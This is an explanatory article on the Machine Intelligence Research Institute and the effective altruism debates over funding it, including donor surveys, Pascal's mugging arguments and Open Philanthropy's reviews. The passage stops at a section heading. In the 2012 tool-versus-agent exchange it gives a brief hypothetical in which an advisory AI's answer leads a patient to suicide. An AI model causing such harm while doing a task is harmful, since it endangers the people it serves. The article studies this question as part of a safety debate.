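# MIRI and effective altruism: the debates over funding it

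## What MIRI is and how it became part of effective altruism

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI risk, the danger that very capable AI systems cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. MIRI is about a decade older than EA, and effective altruists have become some of its main supporters and closest critics.

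Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the development of advanced AI. He then began to worry that such systems might far exceed human abilities and be dangerous. By 2005, when the institute began operating in Silicon Valley, it had shifted its focus to these risks, which most scientists in the field ignored. For the rest of the decade it mostly produced writing and held conferences. From 2006 it ran the Singularity Summit, a series of public meetings on the future of AI, with money from the investor Peter Thiel. The institute was still small in 2011, when its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

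In December 2012 the institute sold its name, its web domain and the Summit, and the next month it renamed itself MIRI. It now made mathematical research its priority. In a programme called Agent Foundations, its researchers studied how an ideal system should reason and make decisions. They hoped this would help with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want. For example, they studied when two programs that can read each other's code will cooperate, and how to build a system that lets its operators correct it.

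MIRI most recently changed its priorities in 2023, when it turned to policy and public communication. It now advocates an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Donors to MIRI therefore funded conferences in 2008, mathematics in 2016 and a public campaign in 2025.

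### The movement and its funders

The phrase "effective altruism" became prominent only in 2013, but some of the movement's institutions are older. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, which investigates charities and publishes a short list of the ones it recommends to donors, mostly in global health. In 2011 GiveWell announced a second project, GiveWell Labs, which grew into the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a 2016 essay by Karnofsky for Open Philanthropy, describes GiveWell Labs as a project for ideas that did not fit GiveWell's usual search for "proven, cost-effective, scalable" programmes. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a smaller grantmaking programme for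 work on humanity's long-term survival, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

The donor list on MIRI's website, *Top Contributors*, counts 4,813 contributors over the organisation's history. Among those active in the past five years, Open Philanthropy has given the most, $15.9 million in total, followed by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, with $5.4 million. SFF has given $3.4 million, and Tallinn has given another $1.6 million under his own name.

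Effective altruists usually compare whole problems before they compare charities, which they call cause prioritisation. For example, they ask whether the next dollar does more good against malaria or against AI risk. Open Philanthropy chose its causes by three criteria: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little money and attention the problem already gets) and tractability (how far extra effort would help). A cause can gain on one criterion and lose on another. Karnofsky describes how a book, an open letter and a gift from Elon Musk drew wide attention to AI risk in 2014 and 2015. These events persuaded him that the problem was important, but they also made him wonder whether it was still neglected.

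Two more terms concern the charity rather than the cause. A charity has *room for more funding* if it could put extra money to good use now. Even an excellent charity can lack it. GiveWell ranked the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes bednets, first at the end of 2011, and over the next two years the ranking brought AMF more than $10 million, which it struggled to spend. At the end of 2013 GiveWell stopped recommending donations until AMF had committed most of the money, but said its opinion of the charity had not fallen. A *general support grant* is money that the recipient may spend as it sees fit. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI in 2019 and 2020 took this form. A funder who gives general support is relying on the organisation's judgement, including its judgement about what to do next, which matters a lot for an organisation that has changed course as often as MIRI.

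### How the two communities met

The link between MIRI and the evaluators goes back to GiveWell's first year. In 2007 Karnofsky and Hassenfeld met several people, mostly in New York, from a circle that read the blog *Overcoming Bias* and, later, the site *LessWrong*. Yudkowsky wrote for both sites, whose main subject was rationality, meaning how to form accurate beliefs and make good decisions. Karnofsky calls the people he met "pre-effective-altruists" because the term did not yet exist and altruism did not seem to him their central interest.

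Among them were Michael Vassar, who was president of the Singularity Institute by 2010, and the researcher Carl Shulman. They introduced Karnofsky to Yudkowsky's views on AI and to a short essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that the future could hold so many lives that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should, in practice, concentrate on reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. Vassar, Shulman and others then argued that AI was an especially important source of that risk. Karnofsky enjoyed their company and liked their habit of stating exactly why they believed things and their preference for hard argument over politeness. But he doubted that he should change his priorities because of their arguments, as he saw few accomplishments behind the ideas.

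Over the next few years the circle became more interested in GiveWell's subject, effective giving. In mid-2010 a *LessWrong* article urged readers to give generously and effectively, and late that year the site held a contest for the best article on efficient charity. Karnofsky believes the site rarely discussed the topic before then. Two organisations that became central to the movement went full-time in 2012: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Karnofsky came to see the community as the closest thing GiveWell had to a peer group.

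Readers had also asked Karnofsky "several times" for his view on the Singularity Institute and the value of donating to it, he wrote in GiveWell's blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010). By 2011 they were asking more often. The questions were awkward for GiveWell because it looked for programmes with a record of measured results, and the institute hoped to prevent something that had never happened. One commenter under the post said that the problem did not suit GiveWell's standard method at all, and Karnofsky agreed. In January 2012 he added that the institute's representatives had first implied that it had no room for more funding, and had later implied that it did, without spelling this out. A few months later he published a long case against donating, though Open Philanthropy later became MIRI's largest funder.

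### What ordinary effective altruists gave

Volunteers have surveyed the movement in most years since 2014, and the results give some idea of how popular MIRI was with individual donors. The clearest figures come from the first survey. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Hurford, Reese and colleagues) found that 77 respondents had donated to MIRI in 2013. Only three charities had more donors: AMF (211), the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (114) and GiveDirectly (101). All three work on poverty and health and were recommended by GiveWell. GiveWell itself had 46 donors, not counting donations meant for its recommended charities. The sample was 813 self-described effective altruists, at a time when 80,000 Hours estimated that the whole movement had between one and two thousand people.

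Fourth place probably overstates MIRI's standing among effective altruists. Nobody has a list of all effective altruists from which to draw a random sample, so the team posted the survey wherever it expected to find them. That included *LessWrong* and MIRI's own mailing list, but GiveWell did not circulate it. At least 288 of the 813 came through the *LessWrong* link. Sampling doesn't fully explain the site's prominence, since *LessWrong* also ranked second among the ways people had found effective altruism in a separate survey that 80,000 Hours ran of its own members. Still, MIRI would very likely have ranked lower in a sample with more GiveWell readers.

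Later surveys are larger but less informative about MIRI. .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* covered 2,352 people and their giving in 2014, and the same three charities ranked highest. For 2015 and 2016, Eve McCormick reports that MIRI was the most popular organisation concerned with the far future, but the questionnaire listed only two such organisations, and the far future raised less money than any other cause. Timing is also a problem, because the 2017 survey collected donation figures for both years from 1,019 people, and a reader of Huw Thomas's analysis calculated from the raw data that about 35% of respondents had not yet joined the movement when 2016 began.

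For 2017, MIRI was again one of the four organisations with the most individual donors, along with AMF, GiveDirectly and GiveWell, but only 494 of the 1,363 people who gave anything said where. The gap was similar the next year, when Rethink Charity counted 1,745 donors, of whom 749 named a charity, and global poverty received the largest sum. The 2019 figures give an upper limit for MIRI, because Rethink Priorities' *Donation*, the statistical supplement to the 2020 survey, groups it with only one other recipient, the Long-Term Future Fund, under "long term and AI". About 18% of the respondents who named any charity, or roughly 78 people, gave a total of $418,403 to one or both. Global poverty charities received $1.7 million from the same respondents.

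MIRI was thus well known in effective altruism and had a fairly steady minority of supporters, but the movement's members mostly gave to fight poverty. Individual members' gifts were also small compared with those of institutions. The median respondent in the 2017 survey gave $655 to charity in 2016. Matching Open Philanthropy's contributions to MIRI would take more than 24,000 such donors, each giving MIRI everything they donated that year.

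Opinion about the cause changed faster. According to McCormick, the share of respondents who wanted no EA resources to go to AI fell from about 16% in the first two surveys to about 6% in 2017. In the San Francisco Bay Area, MIRI's home, 63% called AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 45% elsewhere. Rethink Priorities found that among respondents to the 2019 survey who had changed their preferred cause, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% toward the long-term future and reducing catastrophic and existential risks. The donation figures show no matching rise for MIRI, although they are too incomplete to rule one out.

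### Two separate questions

Sympathy for the cause can grow without any growth in support for MIRI, because a donor has to decide both whether AI risk is a top cause and whether MIRI is a good way to fund work on it. In the 2010 post, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But in the next line he wrote that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor.

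In the comments under the post, Paul Crowley asked whether any charity for people alive today could match one that reduced existential risk by even a relatively small amount. Karnofsky accepted the statement as worded, but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that donors should support the charities then working on such risks. He was also wary of Pascal's mugging, the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff should outweigh every ordinary good.

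Nick Beckstead, who later joined Open Philanthropy, replied with a comparison to voting. In some swing states, a voter has about a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and few people think that makes voting foolish. If a donation had the same chance of lowering existential risk by one percentage point, it would lower the risk by one in a billion on average, which is worth about seven lives even if only people now living count. Beckstead thought it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could do that much.

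Karnofsky replied that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had confidence in the figure, so he did not object to small probabilities as such. But he could not put the institute's chance of success above any particular threshold. Beckstead's calculation gives the value of a reduction in risk, and it can be correct even if the institute would never produce one.

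A donor to MIRI has to choose AI safety as a cause and then choose MIRI from the organisations that work on it. In *Where Some People Donated in 2017*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who gave to MIRI that year, explains both choices. He thought AI safety was the most important, urgent and under-funded cause, which would have justified a gift to any competent group in the field. He chose MIRI based on private information, his personal experience of the organisation and its paper about functional decision theory, an account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices.

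## EA Global 2015 and whether AI risk should come before global poverty

Effective altruists had their most public argument about which causes to prioritise in August 2015, after a conference on Google's campus in Mountain View, California. The conference ran from 31 July to 2 August and was the largest of that year's three main events in EA Global, the movement's main conference series. The other two were in Oxford and Melbourne. One of the best-known sessions at Mountain View was a panel on AI risk. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) lists the panellists as Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom, Nate Soares, Stuart Russell and Daniel Dewey. Russell is a computer scientist who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, and Open Philanthropy hired Dewey that year to survey the field. Soares had just succeeded Luke Muehlhauser as MIRI's executive director, after Muehlhauser left in June to work for Open Philanthropy.

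The programme also covered global poverty. Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving to education, development and renewable energy, spoke just before the AI panel. Jeff Kaufman gave a talk arguing that effective altruists should put global poverty first, which he later wrote up as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). He had expected to sit on a panel, and wrote the talk in the two hours after learning he would be giving one instead.

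Dylan Matthews, a journalist who had often written warmly about effective altruism, praised GiveWell and the movement's work on factory farming in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). But he worried that a movement that had begun by fighting poverty was turning into one that funded computer science to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. Matthews suspected self-interest, because many of those who had concluded that computer science would save the world were computer scientists.

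His description fitted the conversations at the conference better than it fitted the movement's giving. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Musk had made the largest recent gift in the field, $10 million for a programme of research grants. Donors following GiveWell's ranking had given a single bednet charity that much in two years, and most effective altruists still gave to fight poverty.

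MIRI's later talks in the series were more technical. At EA Global in San Francisco, Critch's *Logical induction* (2016) presented MIRI's new method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Soares spoke on the same subject in late 2016 at EAGxOxford, part of a separate series of smaller conferences. MIRI reported that he also joined a panel there on the long-term situation in AI, whose speakers included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In 2017 the philosopher William MacAskill closed EA Global with a plea to "keep EA weird", and the blogger Scott Alexander noted in *Fear And Loathing At Effective Altruism Global 2017* (2017) that the slide for this point was a photograph of Yudkowsky.

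### The argument from 10⁵² lives

When Matthews raised doubts about AI risk at the conference, people commonly replied that even a very small chance of reducing it was worth more than poverty relief, because 10⁵² future people might depend on it. The number comes from Bostrom, who estimates that the future could contain 10⁵⁴ years of human life, or 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each, if people learn to travel between solar systems and emulate human brains in computers. Scott Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes Matthews's account of this estimate at length.

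If this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, the expected number of future lives is 10⁵⁰. Lowering the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then save an expected 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom gives a lower figure, a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. Either gain is far larger than anything a poverty charity could achieve, since only about 8 billion people are alive to be helped.

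Comparing this with poverty relief requires an estimate of what it costs to save a life. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, credits a little over $1 billion of its past funding with saving more than 100,000 lives, or roughly $10,000 per life, in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). At that price, $1,000 saves a tenth of a life. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, $1,000 for AI safety saves more lives in expectation if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 10⁻⁵³. The people Matthews met thought the comparison was so easy because it is very hard to be confident that any effect is smaller than that.

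One of Matthews's two objections was that people make up the probabilities. Giving MIRI $1,000 might lower the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save an expected 10³⁵ lives, or by 10⁻⁶⁶, which would save far less than a trillionth of a life. Matthews doubted that anyone understood AI well enough to tell which figure was closer to the truth.

His other objection was that the same reasoning could justify almost anything. In a passage that Matt Ball reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), Matthews imagined a wizard who says humanity will die out unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. Even if you think the chance that he is right is roughly one in 10²⁰, multiplying that chance by 10⁵² lives gives about 10³² lives, so you should apparently pay him and the next wizard too.

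### Pascal's mugging and the replies

The wizard is an example of Pascal's mugging. A stranger can make a promise as large as he likes, so unless your doubts grow as fast as the promise does, he can always name a payoff large enough to outweigh them. Matthews presented this as a problem for people who give to organisations like MIRI, but Ryan Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI risk* points out that the idea came from Yudkowsky, who had described it as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice.

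Karnofsky and Yudkowsky agree that such arguments are bad. In his 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky recalls that most of the MIRI supporters he met in the early years relied mainly on the argument that, with so much at stake, no other charity could beat MIRI even if MIRI was almost certain to fail. For some time he thought this argument was his main disagreement with them, although MIRI itself had always opposed it.

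Karnofsky also had a statistical reason to distrust huge estimates. He treated an estimate of a charity's value as a noisy measurement and combined it with a prior, which is what one would expect of the charity before seeing the estimate. Suppose charities' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of s. The best guess after an estimate of x is then x / (1 + s²). An estimate of 10 gives a best guess of 5 if s is 1, but only about 0.1 if s is 10. An estimate of 1,000 with an s of 1,000 gives 0.001. So a higher estimate can make a charity look worse if the uncertainty grows too. This depends on the assumption that true values follow a bell curve. If a few charities are millions of times better than average, very high estimates deserve more weight.

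Yudkowsky gave a different reason in a 2013 passage that MIRI quoted in its reply to Matthews. He argued that humanity faces several technologies that could decide its future, including biotechnology and AI, so if one has only a tiny chance of mattering, another probably has a larger chance of mattering just as much, and people should worry about that one.

MIRI went further in its reply, published in late August 2015, just before the Oxford conference. It considered an AI catastrophe highly probable if nobody worked to prevent it, but thought the danger could fall substantially if the field of AI took up alignment research. MIRI said it would turn to other problems if it came to think the risk very unlikely. It did not want effective altruists to donate "just in case", and it expected those who disagreed with its forecast to work on something else.

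The chance that a catastrophe happens is also different from the chance that one person prevents it. Matthews and others had understood Bostrom to say on the panel that AI was a long shot. Bostrom later told MIRI he had meant only that any one member of the audience was very unlikely to save the world. He compared working on AI risk to volunteering in a presidential campaign. Carey quotes Rob Wiblin, another speaker at the conference, who put the chance that one campaign volunteer changes the result at between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Beckstead had made the same point about voting in his exchange with Karnofsky. Yudkowsky applied it to money, arguing that one more dollar adds very little to any large project's chance of success, and that this is a problem only if the whole project has a tiny chance of success.

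Alexander disputed Matthews's lower number, 10⁻⁶⁶. He imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI. In the second before this happens, a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb all strike the researcher, a presidential election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders ends in a tie, and the researcher wins the lottery for the second week running. Alexander multiplied rough odds for all of these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who puts a $1,000 donation's chance of success at 10⁻⁶⁶ must therefore consider this story ten times more likely.

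Alexander is right that 10⁻⁶⁶ is absurd, but the true figure could still be small or even negative. Matthews had also worried that safety research might speed up AI and so bring the catastrophe closer. If a donation is about as likely to do harm as good, the two chances may nearly cancel out, even when neither is tiny. Carey answered that the field aims to advance safety faster than capability, and that it also includes political work and forecasting, which are less likely to backfire. This is a reasonable plan, but a donor still has to judge whether a particular organisation is carrying it out.

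Carey's most general criticism was that Matthews had confused uncertainty with scepticism. Matthews doubted, for example, that human-level AI was possible and that intelligence alone would give a machine power over people. Carey thought that someone who is unsure about such claims should assign them probabilities nearer to 50% than to 10⁻¹⁵. This reasoning works for claims about AI in general, but not for the effect of a donation, which depends on several further steps.

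A made-up example shows how much these steps matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and that $10 billion of safety work would lower it to 9%. On average, each $1,000 would then lower the risk by one in a billion, which is equivalent to saving eight people alive today. The same $1,000 given to GiveWell's recommended charities would save a tenth of a life. On these assumptions, AI safety does far more good per dollar, even without counting 10⁵² future people. But MIRI would do less good than bednets if a dollar given to it were less than 1/80 as useful as the average dollar spent on AI safety, and a research group that has chosen the wrong problem could easily be that much worse. The argument therefore depends less on the size of the future than on whether safety work achieves anything, and on who does it.

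Future people still matter to the comparison, but it doesn't require counting 10⁵² of them or valuing them as highly as people alive today. Carey, following Yudkowsky, suggested giving each future generation 10% of the weight of the present one. Even then, a dozen generations of the same size would together count for 1.2 times as much as everyone now living.

Other replies defended a movement with room for several causes. Staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which organises EA Global, called effective altruism a "big tent". They said that people focused on AI were a minority, and that dismissing the suffering of poor people was indefensible. They added that poverty relief also has long-term benefits, because healthier people become better educated and more productive. Kaufman, who had argued for poverty at the conference, addressed *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015) to people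 who thought AI research was a waste of money and wanted the movement to disown it. Alexander warned that people could also demand that the movement disown animal causes, which Matthews keenly supported, since many find it just as strange to worry about chickens while human families are poor.

These replies make it easier for people with different priorities to share a conference, but they do not help a donor decide where to give. They also leave much of Matthews's article unanswered. A commenter under Carey's post noted that Matthews had mostly written about the movement's lack of diversity, its habit of congratulating itself and the way some attendees talked about global poverty. A good case for AI safety does not address those complaints.

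### How Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk

Karnofsky came to rank AI risk highly without relying on astronomical numbers. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that the most important question for him had been why so few people with relevant expertise were worried. In 2007 he already accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. But he assumed that a topic this important would have experts, and that if they ignored MIRI, they had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to state.

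By 2012, when Karnofsky published his criticisms of MIRI, he thought he knew the main counterargument. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an *agent*, a system that acts on its own to reach a goal. He thought it might instead be a *tool*, which works out an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, much as a mapping program suggests a route. His friends in technical fields often found this idea natural, and none of the MIRI supporters he talked to could explain to his satisfaction why agents were more likely.

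He began to doubt his explanation in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues did not necessarily have reasons for dismissing the risks, and mostly seemed uninterested in them or afraid of looking unserious. In January 2014 his team started a brief investigation. By June he suspected that researchers were neglecting a problem they could make progress on, and had no good grounds for confidence that it could wait.

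Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that year. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Russell agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, so it was unlikely that those colleagues already had a refutation they hadn't shared.

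Karnofsky's team then paused its investigation to wait for a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. According to *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (2015), the guests included researchers from MIRI and Google DeepMind, and the president of the main professional association for AI. Karnofsky thought the open letter that followed was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, but reports from the meeting convinced him that there were no strong hidden counterarguments. He concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

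Karnofsky also had technical reasons. He learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and both methods made it hard to see how a system reached its decisions. He had considered these possibilities before but thought them unlikely.

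If experts have no good counterarguments, that removes a reason to reject MIRI's case but does not strengthen the case itself. Karnofsky's views also depended on one another. He had come to trust the effective altruism community more, partly because it had noticed AI risk early, and this trust made him take its arguments about AI more seriously. He acknowledged this influence and wrote that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind. The technical reasons are the most convincing part of his account because they bear directly on what kind of AI people would build.

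People who now agree on AI risk as a cause give different reasons for it. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told the journalist Ben Smith that about ten years earlier, when the topic still seemed odd, the organisation had seen AI as "a low probability, but a really big outcome" (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). MIRI had insisted in 2015 that the probability was high. A low probability can still be far too large to count as Pascal's mugging, so a funder could reject MIRI's forecast and still treat AI risk as a leading cause.

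### Global health and AI spending in 2026

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the movement, never chose one cause over the other. On 23 July 2026 it raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell had made $418 million in grants in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), and now expected its 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion.

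Some effective altruists thought this was a mistake, arguing that over ten years, money would probably do much more good in fields such as AI and biosecurity than in global health. Others replied that Coefficient Giving had far more than a billion to give away, so the money did not have to come out of its AI budget. One critic accepted that this would make the decision much less objectionable.

The spending figures support the reply. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The two causes are thus receiving roughly equal amounts. Staff time is the main limit on the AI programme, whereas GiveWell can distribute a large sum with little extra work for Coefficient Giving. Moving the billion to AI safety would therefore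 not have produced another billion dollars' worth of good projects that year. Critics could still argue for saving the money until such projects exist.

Coefficient Giving had its own reasons to spend sooner. It expected much more philanthropic money in the coming years, though it warned that this depended on very volatile assets. Once other donors arrive, saving a life will probably cost more. To spend faster, it lowered its standard for global health grants and will now pay up to about $100 for an extra year of healthy life, twice as much as before. Progress in AI was a secondary reason. If people handle very capable AI safely, the world could become rich enough to need less global health aid, which would make bednets worth more today than in twenty years.

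The people Matthews met in 2015 used AI as a reason to give less to the poor, but in 2026 the funder that spends a billion dollars on AI safety treats it as a reason to help them sooner. His worry about the movement's direction remains, though. Some members who work on other causes say they get less out of the community than they did in 2022, now that so much of it revolves around AI. In *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one participant agrees that many kinds of work besides AI safety would still be worth doing if powerful AI arrived, but suspects that people are making small changes to their existing projects when they should be asking whether something else would now do much more good.

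## How GiveWell and Open Philanthropy judged MIRI, 2012 to 2020

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a long *LessWrong* post explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute (Karnofsky, 2012). He thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, but he objected to this institute and its plan. GiveWell endorsed the decision, but Karnofsky alone took responsibility for the arguments.

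The institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, which would show how to give a vastly superhuman system goals that are good for people. Karnofsky doubted that such a theory would make the system safe. Even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and qualified people checked the finished theory before the institute switched its AI on, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. He argued that complex plans usually fail if nobody can test them along the way, and that by the institute's own reasoning even a small error would probably be fatal. He quoted a *LessWrong* commenter, Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still make mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.

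Karnofsky also objected that the institute ignored "tool" AI, which would only advise its user. He believed that practically all existing software could run as a tool. An advanced tool might help people design a safe agent, which would make any earlier theory of Friendliness unnecessary. He thought the institute was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind of AI by assuming that advanced AI would be an agent.

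He also found the institute's picture of the future too specific, because it seemed to require a sudden jump from specialised programs to general intelligence. If AI improved gradually, he thought, people would have much better tools for dealing with the danger, and a theory from 2012 would probably be obsolete. Some of the institute's work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. He concluded that the work would most likely have no effect, but that if it had one, it would raise the risk of extinction.

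The rest of the post was about the organisation. Karnofsky had read most of what the institute published and found no clear answer to his objections. It had few impressive endorsements, and even Peter Thiel, one of its best-known backers, seemed to him to disagree with its views. Its staff and supporters apparently believed they were unusually rational, but they had few achievements to support this and had passed up chances to test themselves. They seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training. In 2009 someone had also stolen $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

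Karnofsky advised donors not to give to the institute. He thought withholding money would help its mission more than giving would, partly because it would push the institute to improve. He suggested that anyone determined to support the cause put money into a donor-advised fund, an account for later charitable grants, and wait for a better opportunity.

### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, had read a draft and replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favour. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies, and the institute sent him about 14,000.

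Yudkowsky answered the objection about tools by arguing that, to give good advice, a tool would still need to model the world, work out what the user wants, search for plans and explain them, and that each of these steps could go wrong. He borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the program reports that death is certain and close. The program has only given information, but the patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky concluded that building a tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He also pointed out that a lot of software, such as trading programs and the controllers of factory robots, acts without human approval because waiting for it would be too slow or expensive.

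Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, added that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent. He denied that the institute's case required a sudden jump in AI. He conceded a lot about the institute's management. Many of his improvements, such as a donor database and proper bookkeeping, came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When a reader complained that no outside accountant audited the institute's books, the answer was that the institute was hiring a bookkeeper to get them ready for an audit.

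The two men also disagreed about what to compare the institute with. Muehlhauser compared it with other groups working on AI risk, mainly Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and argued that each did things the other could not. Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for donations. He thought a charity with a broad mission has to meet a higher standard, because donors cannot easily check whether it is achieving anything. Muehlhauser's comparison is the right one for donors who have already decided to fund work on AI risk, but many of GiveWell's readers had not.

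Karnofsky later lost confidence in his argument about tools, as part of changing his mind about AI risk. *LessWrong* readers have since asked how well the argument held up, in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*. Developers now sell systems that carry out long tasks on their own, as Yudkowsky expected, though people also use them to get answers and then decide for themselves what to do.

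Karnofsky's view of the organisation improved too. In his 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that MIRI had fixed some of the problems he had criticised, especially its lack of focus. He had also relaxed his 2012 distrust of any project without feedback loops, meaning chances to try something, see the result and adjust. After reading about the history of philanthropy, he decided that people had often achieved a great deal mainly by careful reasoning. He still preferred projects with feedback loops, but no longer ruled out charities that lacked them.

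### The 2016 review

By 2016 AI risk was one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, and MIRI was an obvious candidate for a grant. But Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research very hard to judge, because it did not fit into any one academic field and few outsiders had the right background. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, and Daniel Dewey therefore organised a much more thorough review than usual.

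MIRI sent them five papers or results from the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, since a large grant would mostly pay for more new researchers. All five belonged to highly reliable agent design, the part of Agent Foundations that seeks complete, principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. For example, it seems reasonable to give a 10% chance to the claim that some distant digit of pi is a 7, although the digit is fixed. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

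Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four results MIRI had written up as papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight outside academics, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and why it might make AI safer. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

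The advisors concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was the paper on programs that reason about themselves, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Overall, the advisors thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce about as much in one to three years. One reader thought this comparison unfair, because a student working alone on AI safety for that long would be doing extremely well to match MIRI's results.

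The advisors also doubted that the research was relevant. Most did not think solving MIRI's research problems was crucial to making AI safe, though some thought it could help. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This now looks like the soundest part of the verdict, because deep learning dominates the field and MIRI itself later became pessimistic about its research.

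MIRI had predicted that outside reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. Soares had given one paper an 8% chance of impressing them on its own, and another a 20% chance. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) collects the reviews of the three finished papers. Soares (2016) replied to them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* and attached views that Yudkowsky had written down beforehand.

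When it announced the grant, MIRI (2016) called many of the criticisms reasonable but argued that two of the least popular papers had led directly to logical induction. Soares later said that the proof in one of them had taken less than a week. He thought the hard part was noticing which questions to ask, which reviewers could not easily see from the paper. MIRI had also offered a paper accepted by a leading AI conference, but Open Philanthropy excluded it because the paper did not meet the review's other criteria.

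If reviewers would have been unimpressed whether or not the research was good, their reaction is weak evidence about its quality. But this defence leaves outsiders with almost no way to find out whether the research is good. It is also weaker against Dewey's doubts than against those of an academic who read one paper, because Dewey had worked with MIRI before, cared about the same problem and had many conversations with its staff. Soares admitted that he was surprised by how far apart their views were, and blamed himself for answering Dewey's questions badly until late in the process.

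### Why the grant was $500,000

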